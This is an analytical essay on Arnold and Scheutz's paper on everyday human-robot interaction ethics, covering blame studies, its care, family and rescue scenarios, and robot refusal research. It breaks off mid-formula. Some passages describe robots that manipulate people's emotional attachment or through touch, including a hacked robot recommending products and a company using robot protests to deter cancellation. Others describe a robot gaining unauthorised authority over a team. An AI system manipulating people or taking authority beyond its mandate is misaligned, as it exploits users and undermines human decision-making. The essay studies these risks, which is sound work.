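# Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz's "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" and the ethics of everyday human-robot interaction

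## The case for studying robot ethics through moral dilemmas

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Much of the field's work concerns social robots, which communicate with people and take part in their daily life as helpers, companions or teammates. In 2017, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz presented a short paper, *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, at the field's main annual conference, also called HRI, in Vienna. They had both helped build the existing research on the ethics of such robots, and they asked their colleagues to widen it by considering more than life-and-death choices.

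Arnold and Scheutz work at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory in Massachusetts. According to Tufts, the laboratory aims for natural interaction, in which robots take instructions in ordinary language, learn from people as they go, and justify their behaviour by appeal to norms, the shared rules about what one should or should not do in a given kind of situation. Scheutz, a computer scientist, directs the laboratory. His profile page, Tufts HRILab's *Matthias Scheutz*, lists a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana. Arnold is a research associate. According to AI and Faith, an organisation he belongs to, he studied classics and philosophy at Stanford and theological studies at Harvard Divinity School, and did doctoral work in the study of religion at Harvard.

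A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available choice, including doing nothing, breaks a moral requirement or harms someone. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill several people and someone can save them by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their outcomes, favours the switch because more people live. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing, are wrong whatever good they do.

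### Where rules and scores run out

The argument for using moral dilemmas in robotics starts with ordinary accidents rather than runaway trains. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagined a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat sitting on it, frightening the cat so that it leaps off and sprains its ankle. He also imagined a warehouse robot that stops abruptly to avoid a worker, who then runs into it. Both machines have safety measures, which fail because nobody foresaw the situation. New situations keep arising, and designers have even less control over a robot that learns on the job.

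Scheutz then tried the obvious repairs one at a time. Suppose a robot has a rule to perform an action in a situation where that action is wrong. An engineer can have the robot check a list of forbidden actions first. The robot then does nothing, which may also be wrong, so the engineer adds "do nothing" to the list and has the robot take the best remaining action. This works unless every action is on the list. In that case the rule selects no action, so the robot does nothing, even though that is forbidden.

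The engineer might rely on utility, the numerical score by which a robot ranks its options. But the highest-scoring action may not be the least harmful unless the score includes penalties for moral harm, and adding these penalties creates new problems. The robot may not know who will suffer or how badly, and finding out can itself do harm. For example, a military transport robot carrying wounded soldiers might have to drive them into enemy territory to learn whether it could rescue others. Moral harm must also be measured on the same scale as ordinary factors such as energy use. Depending on the penalty for using energy, the robot either carries an injured person to hospital or calls for help and waits, though saving energy hardly seems worth a life. In an emergency, the robot may also have no time for the calculation.

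The argument relies on two examples. In the first, a robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. In the second example, a self-driving car detects a boy running into the road after his ball. The car cannot brake in time, and if it swerves, it will hit a parked car with a person inside.

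Scheutz thought a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether she could justify the breach to her supervisor afterwards, and that sympathy would also influence her. He wanted robots to have something comparable, which he and his collaborators at Tufts and Brown University call moral competence. A morally competent robot can recognise, follow, reason about and explain norms.

With Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, he also put the problem in formal terms. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is physically possible that", a dilemma consists of three statements:

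OA, OB, ¬◇(A ∧ B)

In a moral dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. For the care robot, A is giving the drug and B is withholding it. Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" turns this into a contradiction, because if the robot ought to do each, it ought to do both, and the principle then implies that it can. Scheutz and Malle noticed that the robot could use the same principle to escape the dilemma. Since it cannot get permission, it has no duty to do so, and it may give the drug and keep a record of its reasoning for the supervisor. This seems too easy, because the argument doesn't depend on the drug being harmless. By the same reasoning, the robot would have no duty to ask before giving a dangerous drug whenever the network failed, and some other rule would have to stop it.

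They went on to argue that dilemmas can arise in almost any ordinary situation. If an action would hurt one person and inaction would hurt another, a robot faces a dilemma as soon as someone orders it to act or to refrain. This shows that dilemmas are possible everywhere, but not how common they are, which a designer with limited time would want to know. Still, a robot that meets even a few of them needs some way to decide what to do, and the people around it will judge the result. Scheutz and Malle, writing about a self-driving car that cannot avoid endangering someone, concluded that researchers should find out what ordinary people expect of such machines.

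### Whom people blame

Arnold and Scheutz co-wrote the first study to compare people's moral judgments of humans and robots, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015). In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read a version of the trolley problem in which the agent at the switch was either a human or an advanced repair robot. They judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether the agent's decision was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

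Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly of the robot, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. Most thought it permissible for the human to make the sacrifice, yet they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. If this difference, known as the human-robot asymmetry, holds, an engineer cannot simply copy decent human conduct into a machine, because people may blame the machine for it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) connects the result with a later set of more than 80 randomised experiments, whose researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

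For *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz worked with a designer, Jodi Forlizzi, to add drawings to the story, because the text alone left open what sort of robot participants had in mind. In the first experiment, some of the 633 participants saw a mechanical-looking robot and others saw a humanoid one, with the same text. Only the mechanical robot produced the asymmetry, while participants judged the humanoid much as they judged the human.

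The evidence for that "only" is thin. A direct comparison of the two robots did not reach statistical significance (p = .11). The researchers reported that a second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry. A third, with 423, did show the pattern, but weakly. The comparison between the mechanical robot and the human gave p = .08. The p-value of .031 given for the version without pictures is one-sided, and would be about .06 on the usual two-sided test. The asymmetry also vanished when the first experiment's text described directing the train "toward the single miner" rather than just switching it to a side rail. About a third of participants in the first two experiments refused to treat a machine as something one can blame.

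*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) extended this research to Japan. The first experiment had 503 Japanese participants. The second compared 712 people in Japan with 422 in the United States. In its story, the agent could stop the train only by opening a chute through which a worker would fall to his death. The average blame ratings follow, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

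| Experiment | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first (neutral wording, mechanical robot) | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third (with picture, mechanical robot) | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

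In the 2016 rows, people blamed the robot more for holding back than for acting. In the 2021 rows, they blamed it more for acting, as they did the human. The weaker claim that people blame a robot more than a human for holding back still has reasonable support. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of studies with over 3,000 American participants that found a small average effect size of 0.25. In their own second experiment, the American sample showed no significant effect, which they attribute partly to its being the smaller of the two samples.

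The evidence is weaker for the other half of the 2015 result, that people find the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the first of the original experiments and found that 73.5% of participants had called it permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that chance could easily produce. Later American replications found no difference in what people thought the two agents may do. Japanese participants did allow the robot more, with 50.6% calling the action permissible for the robot in the chute story and 39.7% for the human. Americans therefore seem to apply much the same norm to both agents but to blame the robot more when it fails to act. One explanation Komatsu and colleagues offer is that people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate, but not why a robot would.

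They also say that they keep using trolley cases to learn which norms to build into robots whose decisions have grave consequences, since a dilemma forces the norms into open conflict. They have no interest in sorting people into utilitarians and deontologists, and they think recent work has undermined that use of the problem.

### When doing nothing is not an option

Trolley cases are ambiguous because refusing to kill and doing nothing are the same choice. Someone who blames the robot for not pulling the switch may want it to save the most lives, or may think a robot that stands idle in an emergency is useless.

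In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) removed the option of doing nothing. The Helsinki-led group ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants. In the basic story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone ends up in the water, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. If people only wanted robots to save as many lives as possible, they should have preferred the robot to rescue the motorboaters.

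In the first study, participants rated the robot's decision about one point lower on a seven-point scale when it saved the two culprits than when it saved the one innocent man. For the human lifeguard, the gap was about a third of a point and not significant. Later studies separated the effects of guilt and numbers. When the fisherman was the drunk one, participants most disliked a robot's decision to save him and leave two innocent people to drown. When the parties were equally guilty or innocent, participants wanted the larger number saved, and they marked the robot down more than the human for saving only one.

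That last result shows that people are stricter with robots than with humans about saving more people, even when no one can stand idle. Idleness therefore does not fully explain the trolley findings. But the demand to save more people no longer held when some of those in the story were guilty. Sundvall and colleagues concluded that people hold robots more firmly than humans to whichever norm stands out most. Across the pooled studies, participants rated a robot's decision to save the guilty clearly lower than a human's, but rated its decision to save the innocent about the same. The researchers' story also had fewer lives at stake than the trolley cases, so they could not tell which difference from the trolley format changed the result. The 2015 study used only one kind of story, so it does not give engineers enough reason to build utilitarian robots.

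The effect of appearance is also unsettled. In two of the Helsinki-led experiments, people judged the human-like robot more harshly for saving the culprits, whereas in the 2016 study, drawings of a humanoid robot had brought judgments of it closer to those of a human. Laakasuo (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, found that people rated decisions by robots with human-like faces as less moral than the same decisions by humans or plainer robots. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) describes the wider evidence on blaming artificial agents as mixed and heavily dependent on context.

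### The dispute over self-driving cars

Scheutz's second example, the car and the boy, is part of a larger argument. According to Gizmodo Australia's *What would you do if you saw a self-driving car hit a person?*, an online platform called the Moral Machine has gathered millions of decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, such as its passengers or pedestrians. The idea is that these data could help machines make such decisions.

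In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thought trolley cases were the wrong place to look for the ethics of self-driving cars. The cases assume that the car has enough control to choose its victim but too little to avoid the crash, and these assumptions are hard to reconcile. They also call for a moral answer where a society with divided opinions needs a political one. He recommended studying ordinary driving instead, such as the approach to a crosswalk with a poor view. How much to slow down there is also an ethical question, because it involves a tradeoff between safety and mobility, and a whole fleet of cars will apply the same answer thousands of times a day.

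Geoff Keeling replied to objections of this kind in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that it matters little whether a car ever encounters a trolley case. The cases are thought experiments that test whether one factor, such as the number of people at risk, makes a moral difference when everything else is held fixed. The resulting principles can then inform decisions about ordinary traffic.

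Keeling is right that rarity alone does not invalidate a thought experiment. But a principle for choosing between certain deaths needs much more work before it applies to a one-in-a-million risk at a crosswalk. The blame studies also give some reason to doubt that people's judgements will carry over unchanged, since a change of wording was enough to remove the asymmetry. Himmelreich's objection to strained assumptions applies much more to Scheutz's car than to his care robot, whose difficulty requires only a lost wireless connection.

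## What the 2017 paper argues

*Beyond Moral Dilemmas* mainly argues that too much HRI research on ethics relies on short, task-based experiments in which one person interacts with one robot. Arnold and Scheutz's examples include studies of whether people hold a robot accountable, how they respond when it cheats or objects to a command, and how honest they are when one is nearby. Experiments this short cannot show how years of living with a robot affect a household. Arnold and Scheutz worried, for instance, that people might come to prefer their own companion robot to other people. Himmelreich made a similar argument about self-driving cars a year later, calling for more attention to crosswalks and less to crashes.

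Arnold and Scheutz also fault public debate for following films and headlines. In their summary on the laboratory's website, they write that killer robots and sex robots crowd out the subjects they care about. Meanwhile, companies were selling products before anyone had thought through the ethics. The paper's examples are Teslas, which they say were already on the road with no ethical provision for minimising harm in a critical situation, and a talking Barbie, whose makers might have meant it to chat idly or to steer small children.

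Despite its title, the paper never discusses the trolley problem. The word "dilemmas" appears once in the body, in a list. The only other support for the title's contrast is a remark that most discussions of self-driving cars leave out the reasoning and debate in which a robot on a team would take part. Arnold and Scheutz do not reject research on dilemmas, so "beyond" in the title means "more than". They cite their 2015 trolley study as part of what HRI had already achieved. In 2018 they joined Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues in defending trolley problems against the charge of being unrealistic (*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*), much as Keeling did later.

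### Body and touch

A robot's body starts to affect people before the robot has done anything useful. People infer from its looks whether it is likeable or clever, and from its movements what it is trying to do. Touch may have a deeper effect, since it helps primates form bonds. Arnold and Scheutz expected that contact with robots, especially soft ones, might have similar effects whatever the designers intended. They cite findings that people respond more to a robot in the room than to one on a screen, and that touching a robot can be physiologically arousing. They also cite a finding from psychology that a warm cup of coffee can make people more trusting. The argument depends a good deal on results like this one from other fields, and on whether they also apply to robots.

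Most public attention to physical contact with robots had gone to sex robots. Arnold and Scheutz accepted that these might encourage abuse and exploitation, but they doubted that anyone could treat them as a separate type. Bathing someone, helping them after a fall or sitting with them while they sleep is just as physical, and the person may come to rely on the robot without noticing. People have conventions for expressing sympathy in words, but it is much less clear what they should make of robot-initiated touch, such as a pat on the back. The question is especially delicate in elder care, where abuse and lack of consent are already concerns.

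This part of the argument uses a scenario set in a family living room. A domestic robot moves around people on the floor and can make gestures such as a reassuring shoulder pat and a high five. Its designers also made it play the company's jingle during high fives, or when someone touches it and looks happy. A child plays a hand-clapping game with the robot, makes a mistake as the game speeds up, and pushes the robot in frustration. The parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot recognises the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and motions for the child to sit in its warm lap.

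The robot is gentle, and the child probably feels better, but the robot has stepped in just when the parent and child would otherwise have had to make up. If this happens often, the child may learn to go to the robot for comfort. Arnold and Scheutz ask when such behaviour would violate norms of intimacy, family bonds, consent or dignity, or would at least weaken the usual ways of building good relationships. They also ask where designing for engagement ends and manipulating people's vulnerabilities begins. They never return to the jingle, although it is the clearest candidate for manipulation in the scenario, because the company has arranged for a child to hear its advertisement at happy moments.

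Arnold and Scheutz were blunter in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics* (2017), where they warned that robots whose bodies invite touch may manipulate, deceive or harm people. In "Beyond Moral Dilemmas", they mention deception only to say that a particular therapeutic system need not be deceptive.

Arnold and Scheutz propose studying situations like the one in the living room by varying the robot's physical cues in small steps. Researchers could test how best to distract a child, or how best to bring the child into contact with other people in the room. Running both tests on the same robot would be useful, because a robot that distracts children well might be bad at reuniting them with their parents. Posture, temperature and surface texture might all matter, and so might whether the robot changes them in response to someone's mood. Arnold and Scheutz also want to know whether touch leads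 people to specific beliefs, for example that a robot is smart about finances or wise about relationships, which a questionnaire about the robot's likeability would not reveal.

### Competing interests

Other people often have a stake in a conversation between one person and one robot, even though it looks private. The robot may be working for that person, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. The person may treat it as a confidant, as a witness with some moral authority, or as a tool of whoever controls its code.

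Sometimes the interests are compatible. Arnold and Scheutz describe work with occupational therapists on a vehicle for young patients. The child's immediate interest is for the vehicle to avoid obstacles by itself, but the therapists want the child to learn to steer, so the system prioritizes learning. The child can understand how the system works and still benefit from it, so nobody has to trick the child. The film *Robot and Frank* shows a less happy arrangement, in which a robot carefully looks after an old man's diet and health without recognizing that it is also helping him break the law.

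The scenario for competing interests falls somewhere between these. A robot attendant in a senior centre brings residents food, books and blankets, and enforces the rules of the common area. Staff depend on it to report obvious physical distress or erratic behaviour. One resident has begun talking to the robot at length and relies on it to remember earlier conversations. Staff notice the resident's mood has improved. Recently, though, the resident has been bringing in high-sugar food, against the wishes of the family and medical providers, and other residents are asking for more time with the robot. One evening, the resident asks it to stay past the usual hours to discuss a "private" matter about their health and treatment. They want it to keep the conversation confidential because they feel the family and doctors will not listen.

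The resident's excellent rapport with the robot, a quality that HRI researchers often measure, has helped to cause the problem. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the robot may need to be more adversarial. It may do better to state the limits of its confidentiality and disappoint the resident than to avoid a necessary conflict to preserve an imagined bond. Scheutz had already described a care robot whose owner grows deeply grateful for its help and forms a unidirectional bond, an emotional attachment that the robot cannot return. "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" mentions such bonds only briefly, even though the resident's request seems to depend on one.

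Human therapists and carers handle such requests by keeping professional boundaries. The comparison is limited, because a robot has no personal life to separate from its job and may be able to watch, record and transmit far more than a carer could. Arnold and Scheutz therefore consider having the robot withdraw from the one-on-one exchange altogether, so that it does not stand in for people or institutions that should represent their own interests directly.

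Designers also have to decide what the robot remembers. Arnold and Scheutz distinguish retentive listening, in which the robot keeps what a person tells it, from receptive listening, which is for someone who wants no record of their words. The distinction is useful, but it would not solve the robot's problem at the senior centre. The resident values the robot's memory on other evenings, and even if the robot kept no record of this conversation, it might still have heard about a symptom that staff expect it to report.

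Arnold and Scheutz suggest experiments in which researchers introduce a challenge, or an appeal to someone else's interest, into a conversation and observe how people's expectations of the robot change. For example, a researcher could have the robot mention a worried relative and see whether the participant becomes more guarded.

### Decisions in groups

In the remaining scenario, a rescue team of National Guard members and civilian volunteers patrols neighbourhoods after a flood. They will work together for days if not weeks. The team has a robot that can talk, use a communications network and travel on water or land. Team members call out when they find a stranded person or pet, or a building under threat. One Guard member leads, but she needs the others' reports to make a plan. The robot often receives information that contradicts those reports, including information about which area needs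 attention first.

Arnold and Scheutz distinguish the best decision for the team from the best method for reaching good decisions in future. Suppose the robot correctly insists that the team should go north, but contradicts a volunteer in front of everyone. The team goes to the right place, but the volunteer may be slower to speak up the next day, when the robot is wrong. A study that checked only whether the team went north would count this as a success.

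A robot with a chain of command can respond to incompatible orders from two people by saying that it is authorised to follow only one of them. But this reply is not much use when the robot has information that its authorised commander lacks, because the team then needs it to give reasons as well as obey. If the robot is right often enough, it may also gain authority that nobody gave it. Arnold and Scheutz think some of these problems would not arise with ordinary decision-support software, because people do not see the software as an agent with a place in the group.

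Arnold and Scheutz therefore want researchers to study how people interact with each other after working with a robot, as well as how they interact with the robot. Most existing measures recorded only simple attributions, such as whether people trusted the robot or saw it as part of their group. A team might score highly on both even if its members had stopped consulting one another.

Arnold and Scheutz's most concrete proposal is an experiment in which a group solves a puzzle similar to Escape the Room. The group would have a main task, such as crossing a ravine together, and relational goals, such as cooperating or getting to know one another. Researchers would record how the group deliberates and decides instead of relying only on what members say about the robot afterwards. The experiment could show how a robot changes the way people argue, but a low-stakes puzzle may not show how far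 a rescue team, exhausted in its second week of work, would defer to the robot.

### Demands on method

Arnold and Scheutz therefore call for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over weeks, months or longer, though they admit that these are hard to organise. They also note that some effects may appear in less than the half hour or so of a standard session, and that even a brief laboratory visit might produce a visceral reaction worth following up. Researchers should therefore match the length of a study to the effect they are looking for.

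They also want robots compared with phones, tablets, televisions and games consoles. Their example is iPal, a child-minding robot. According to Mother Jones' *Robots Are Coming to Steal Your Children Away*, the founder of the company behind it said it could keep children aged three to eight busy for "a couple of hours" without an adult. The roboticist Noel Sharkey responded, "This is awful." Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a tablet might be a fairer comparison than a babysitter. For many families it probably would be, but a robot could easily be better than a tablet and still be a poor way for a young child to spend every afternoon.

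People debating robots often start with a human role, such as teacher, therapist or lover, and assume that a robot will take it over. Arnold and Scheutz would rather study robots that complement what people do, perhaps from the edge of a group. For example, a robot can help a rescue team by correcting a mistaken belief without being a teammate.

Arnold and Scheutz's rule about vulnerable people is harder to follow. They write that it would be an ethical violation to experiment with the people robots are supposed to support, and they propose studying other participants in carefully designed social situations. But people who are not lonely or ill may react quite differently to a robot that offers to listen. Read literally, the rule would also seem to exclude work they cite with approval, including the therapists' vehicle and a study of a robot in a nursing home. Their alternative is also problematic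 because it involves situations in which participants "feel compelled to voluntarily disclose" things they would rather not share.

An experimenter would also need clearer definitions than the paper gives. Arnold and Scheutz invoke context throughout, and their scenarios show why it matters. They often mention trust, usually in a list with other qualities, but never define it. They mention dignity three times, always in passing. To test whether the robot's warm lap wears away a child's dignity, an experimenter would first have to decide what counts as a loss of dignity.

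### Whether the scenarios are dilemmas

A sceptic could say that the senior-centre robot still faces a moral dilemma, despite the paper's title. If it keeps the secret, it may fail the staff and endanger the resident. If it passes the secret on, it betrays someone who trusted it, and if it refuses to listen, the resident may tell nobody. Scheutz had already argued that any ordinary decision could turn into a dilemma, and his example of a patient asking for a painkiller closely resembles this one. The 2017 scenarios include more people and more detail about the setting, but Arnold and Scheutz never rank the interests involved or say what the robot should do.

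The objection does not work against the living-room scenario, because that robot never has to choose between two wrongs. Any harm would build up over many pats and jingles, and the company made the important choices before the child lost the game. Arnold and Scheutz have therefore identified a possible harm that someone looking only for dilemmas would miss.

It applies more strongly to the senior-centre scenario, though the answer depends on how strictly one defines a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that a conflict between two requirements is a genuine dilemma only if neither overrides the other. Socrates thought it wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who had lost his mind. The duty to repay a debt conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, but preventing harm is clearly more important. The resident's secret might be equally easy to judge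 once the robot has heard it. A plan to stop taking essential medicine would be a strong reason to tell someone, whereas embarrassment about a treatment would not.

The entry also describes self-imposed dilemmas, such as when a person knowingly makes two conflicting promises. A robot that has to report symptoms would create such a dilemma by promising secrecy. Arnold and Scheutz tentatively recommend that its designers prevent this by having it explain its limits before the resident begins. This sensible recommendation is the closest they come to a verdict.

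Arnold and Scheutz would answer the sceptic that such a case calls for "a negotiation" more than a solution, and that possibly no single interest will come out of it intact. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck (2011) defends a similar view of moral problems in general. In *Ethics as Design*, she points out that people facing an ethical problem have to come up with possible responses as well as evaluate them. Kasenberg and colleagues apply this thought to robots with what they call a moral quasi-dilemma, in which every course of action the agent knows about breaks some moral requirement, but one it has not yet found may satisfy them all. For example, a train driver with ten seconds before the junction might find an unfamiliar lever in the cab that saves everyone. A robot in this position should keep looking for as long as it safely can, then stop in time to carry out the least bad plan it has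 found.

The senior-centre robot has time to look for other options. It could offer to help the resident raise the matter with a doctor, or find a member of staff the resident trusts. But Kasenberg and colleagues warn that exploring by acting can make things worse, and a sympathetic question might draw out a secret that the robot then has to report. The flood-rescue team has much less time, and people may drown while it negotiates.

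Negotiation can also leave a question unanswered. In *The Moral Designer*, van Amerongen (2004) criticises an example from Whitbeck's 1998 book on engineering ethics on these grounds. A town can afford to improve only one of two intersections, one with a few fatal accidents and the other with many minor ones. Whitbeck proposes cheaper signs at both. Van Amerongen accepts that this may be the better plan, but the plan leaves open how to weigh minor accidents against deaths, and Whitbeck offers no criterion for judging whether a compromise is good. The same problem arises at the senior centre. If the resident will not involve the family and the family insists on knowing, somebody still has to decide whose interest comes first.

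Arnold and Scheutz can fairly reply that they were proposing research and did not have to supply a decision rule. They also had a reason to distrust fixed rankings. In *Relational Enhancement*, a paper on human-robot teams, Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) had doubted that anyone could assign values to goals such as efficiency and personal dignity that would hold in every situation. This reply justifies the paper's scope, but the proposed experiments could not settle the conflicts by themselves. Suppose a study found that residents confide half as much in a robot that first explains what it must report. The staff would still have to decide whether the honest warning was worth the lost comfort. Arnold and Scheutz hope that such research will help people assess which uses of social robots are "permissible or preferable", but that assessment requires a moral standard as well as data.

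## How the paper fits the Tufts laboratory's other work

The Tufts laboratory has pursued two lines of research, one on how a robot should decide what to do and one on how robots affect the people around them. "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" belongs mainly to the second. Its scenarios concern a child's attachments, a resident's trust and a rescue team's habits, and none includes a procedure for the robot to reach a decision. But Arnold and Scheutz also saw studies of these effects as groundwork for the research on decisions. They wrote that the idea of a "morally competent" robot would have much less substance without better ways to measure how robots and people work in groups.

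### How a robot should decide

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A moral Turing test does the same with moral questions. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, rejected this standard because it rests on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. It could also do less good than its abilities allow. If a care robot could spot a dangerous drug interaction that most nurses would miss, it would have to stay silent about it to pass for a nurse. The laboratory's trolley studies suggest a further problem, since people who judge robots and humans differently may not want a robot to act exactly as a human would.

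Arnold and Scheutz proposed verification instead. Engineers would design a robot to represent its norms explicitly and reason from them in a way others can inspect, and its actions would have to follow reliably from that reasoning. With the care robot whose patient begs for a painkiller, an inspector could do more than a judge who only reads the robot's answers. The inspector could find the rule about consulting a supervisor, see what would lead the robot to set it aside, and check that the robot behaves accordingly.

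*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that passing the rejected test is sufficient to show that a machine can act morally, though a machine that fails may also be able to. This somewhat weakens the complaint about nurses and drug interactions, because failing by being better than a human doesn't count against a robot. The worry about deception remains. Besides knowing whether a robot can act morally, a hospital also needs to know what it will do on the ward next month, which verification is meant to establish.

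Scheutz has since patented a system for checking robots before they act. According to Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, the system clones the robot's operating system and runs the clone through simulated tests. If the clone fails, the system can override the robot's intended actions or shut it down. The tests measure conduct against norms, so seeming human doesn't help a robot pass. But they can cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate, so they could easily miss accidents like the ones with the vacuum cleaner and the warehouse robot that Scheutz imagined years earlier in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*.

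The laboratory's work on refusing orders shows the same preference for explicit reasons. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) set out five conditions for accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the action, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now given its other goals. Its role must oblige it to obey this person, and the action must not violate a norm. If a condition fails, the robot can give that as its reason for refusing.

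Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it does not know how to do something, so Briggs and colleagues spend more effort defending refusals based on roles and norms. They show why these refusals are needed with examples of robots that are too obliging. One follows a stranger who stops it in the street. Another leaves the common area of a care home, where it is supposed to stay, because a resident wants help in her room. A third rips a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank.

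They also report experiments in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of coloured soda cans. The robot was finishing the red tower when each participant met it, and it protested when told to knock that tower down. If the participant insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. Nearly all the participants who still had other towers left responded to the protest by choosing one of those instead. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task while the robot was still refusing. The effect appeared with humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and with spoken and written protests.

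These results are encouraging for anyone who wants robots to talk people out of causing harm. They are also a little alarming, because the robot's protests changed what people did even though it felt no distress and nothing of moral importance depended on the red tower. A company could use the same behaviour to discourage a robot's owner from cancelling a subscription.

### Attachment and deception

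Scheutz had worried about this kind of influence before he came to Tufts. *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, which he wrote at Indiana University, is a one-page version of an argument he developed in a 2012 book chapter. He warned that others can exploit a person's one-sided attachment to a robot. For example, a hacker might take over a household robot and have it recommend products to an owner who trusts it. Empathy and guilt usually keep people from using their friends like this, but the robot will most likely feel neither. Scheutz thought that robots able to exploit human emotions might even destroy human societies, though the product example is weak support for so large a claim.

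As a remedy, he suggested building robots with emotional mechanisms of their own, as a basis for feelings about themselves and others. This might not help. A hacker who controls the robot could presumably switch off its guilt. Owners would also have trouble telling a robot that has feelings from one that only displays them, and the displays are enough to create the bond.

By 2017, Arnold and Scheutz's advice had changed direction. In *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, they recommended that designers model intimacy with a soft robot on a person's bond with a tool. A carpenter may be very fond of an old plane without thinking it cares about her. Arnold and Scheutz also wanted designers to balance the appeal of touch against the risk of emotional manipulation, and to have robots steer users away from destructive behaviour that soft bodies might encourage.

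The tool model helps explain how a robot can deceive someone without making a false statement. If a warm, soft body leads a lonely person to believe that the robot is fond of him, that belief is false, and the designer may have profited from it. But the model is difficult to follow in practice, because the features that make a soft robot comforting are largely the ones that make it seem like more than a tool. The model also conflicts with Scheutz's earlier remedy, because a robot that really had feelings about its owner would no longer be just a tool.

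Sex robots raise the same questions more obviously. In 2016 Scheutz and Arnold published what they describe as the first systematic survey of attitudes towards sex with robots. They expanded the survey in *Intimacy, Bonding, and Sex Robots* (2017) and found similar differences between men and women. They concluded that HRI researchers should study intimacy, a broader subject than sexuality. This fits their refusal in "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" to treat sex robots as a separate type. However, the surveys measured people's opinions of hypothetical robots, which are weak evidence of how attached an owner would become.

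Researchers also disagreed about what attachment to a robot meant. Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, noticed that many HRI studies borrowed a loose definition from design research, on which attachment is the sum of someone's good experiences with an object. Readers then took the results to be about attachment in the psychologist's sense, which began with infants and their caregivers and is much stronger. The framework, from 2021, uses four criteria from that psychological tradition:

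- The attachment figure is a secure base, giving the person enough confidence to explore.
- It is a safe haven, comforting the person in distress.
- The person seeks to be near it.
- Separation from it causes the person distress.

A strong attachment meets all four criteria to a high degree, while a weak one meets only a few or meets them all only slightly. By this standard, the child whom the robot invites onto its lap in the 2017 scenario has at most a safe haven. Nobody knows whether the child would venture further because the robot was there, or grieve if the family sent the robot back. Researchers could test Arnold and Scheutz's fears about family bonds by looking for these signs.

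Rabb and colleagues take no position on whether attachment to robots is good or bad, but their survey of other attachments bears on Scheutz's warning. People become attached to blankets, homes, favourite television characters and gods, and some experiments suggest that they turn to objects more after thinking about how unreliable other people are. Many of these attachments are one-way, and few people think a child's blanket is dangerous. The robot in Scheutz's example is different because a third party can speak through it. The danger therefore depends at least as much on who controls the robot as on whether it can love its owner back.

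### A good working relationship

In *Relational Enhancement*, Wilson and colleagues considered how a robot might build a good relationship with someone over months of shared work. They used three criteria. Efficiency is how much the team achieves with its time and resources. Solidarity is the members' shared understanding of the team's goals and their consideration for each other. Prosocial concern is their regard for everyone else the work affects.

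In their deliberately trivial example, Oscar, a human, and Walter, a robot, are clearing balls off a football field before another team arrives. Oscar collects the orange balls and Walter the white ones. Walter finishes early and sees an orange ball nearby, while Oscar is at the far end of the field. Picking it up would be efficient, but it might make Oscar feel slow or useless. If Walter leaves it, Oscar can finish his own job, but the next team may have to wait.

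Wilson and colleagues suggested that Walter could ask permission, and they wrote out when this norm would apply. Walter must have nothing else to do and be capable of the task. Nobody else may already be doing it, Walter must be under no obligation to help, and it must be desirable for Oscar to trust Walter more. The condition about capability should read:

Req(α) − Cap(R) = ∅

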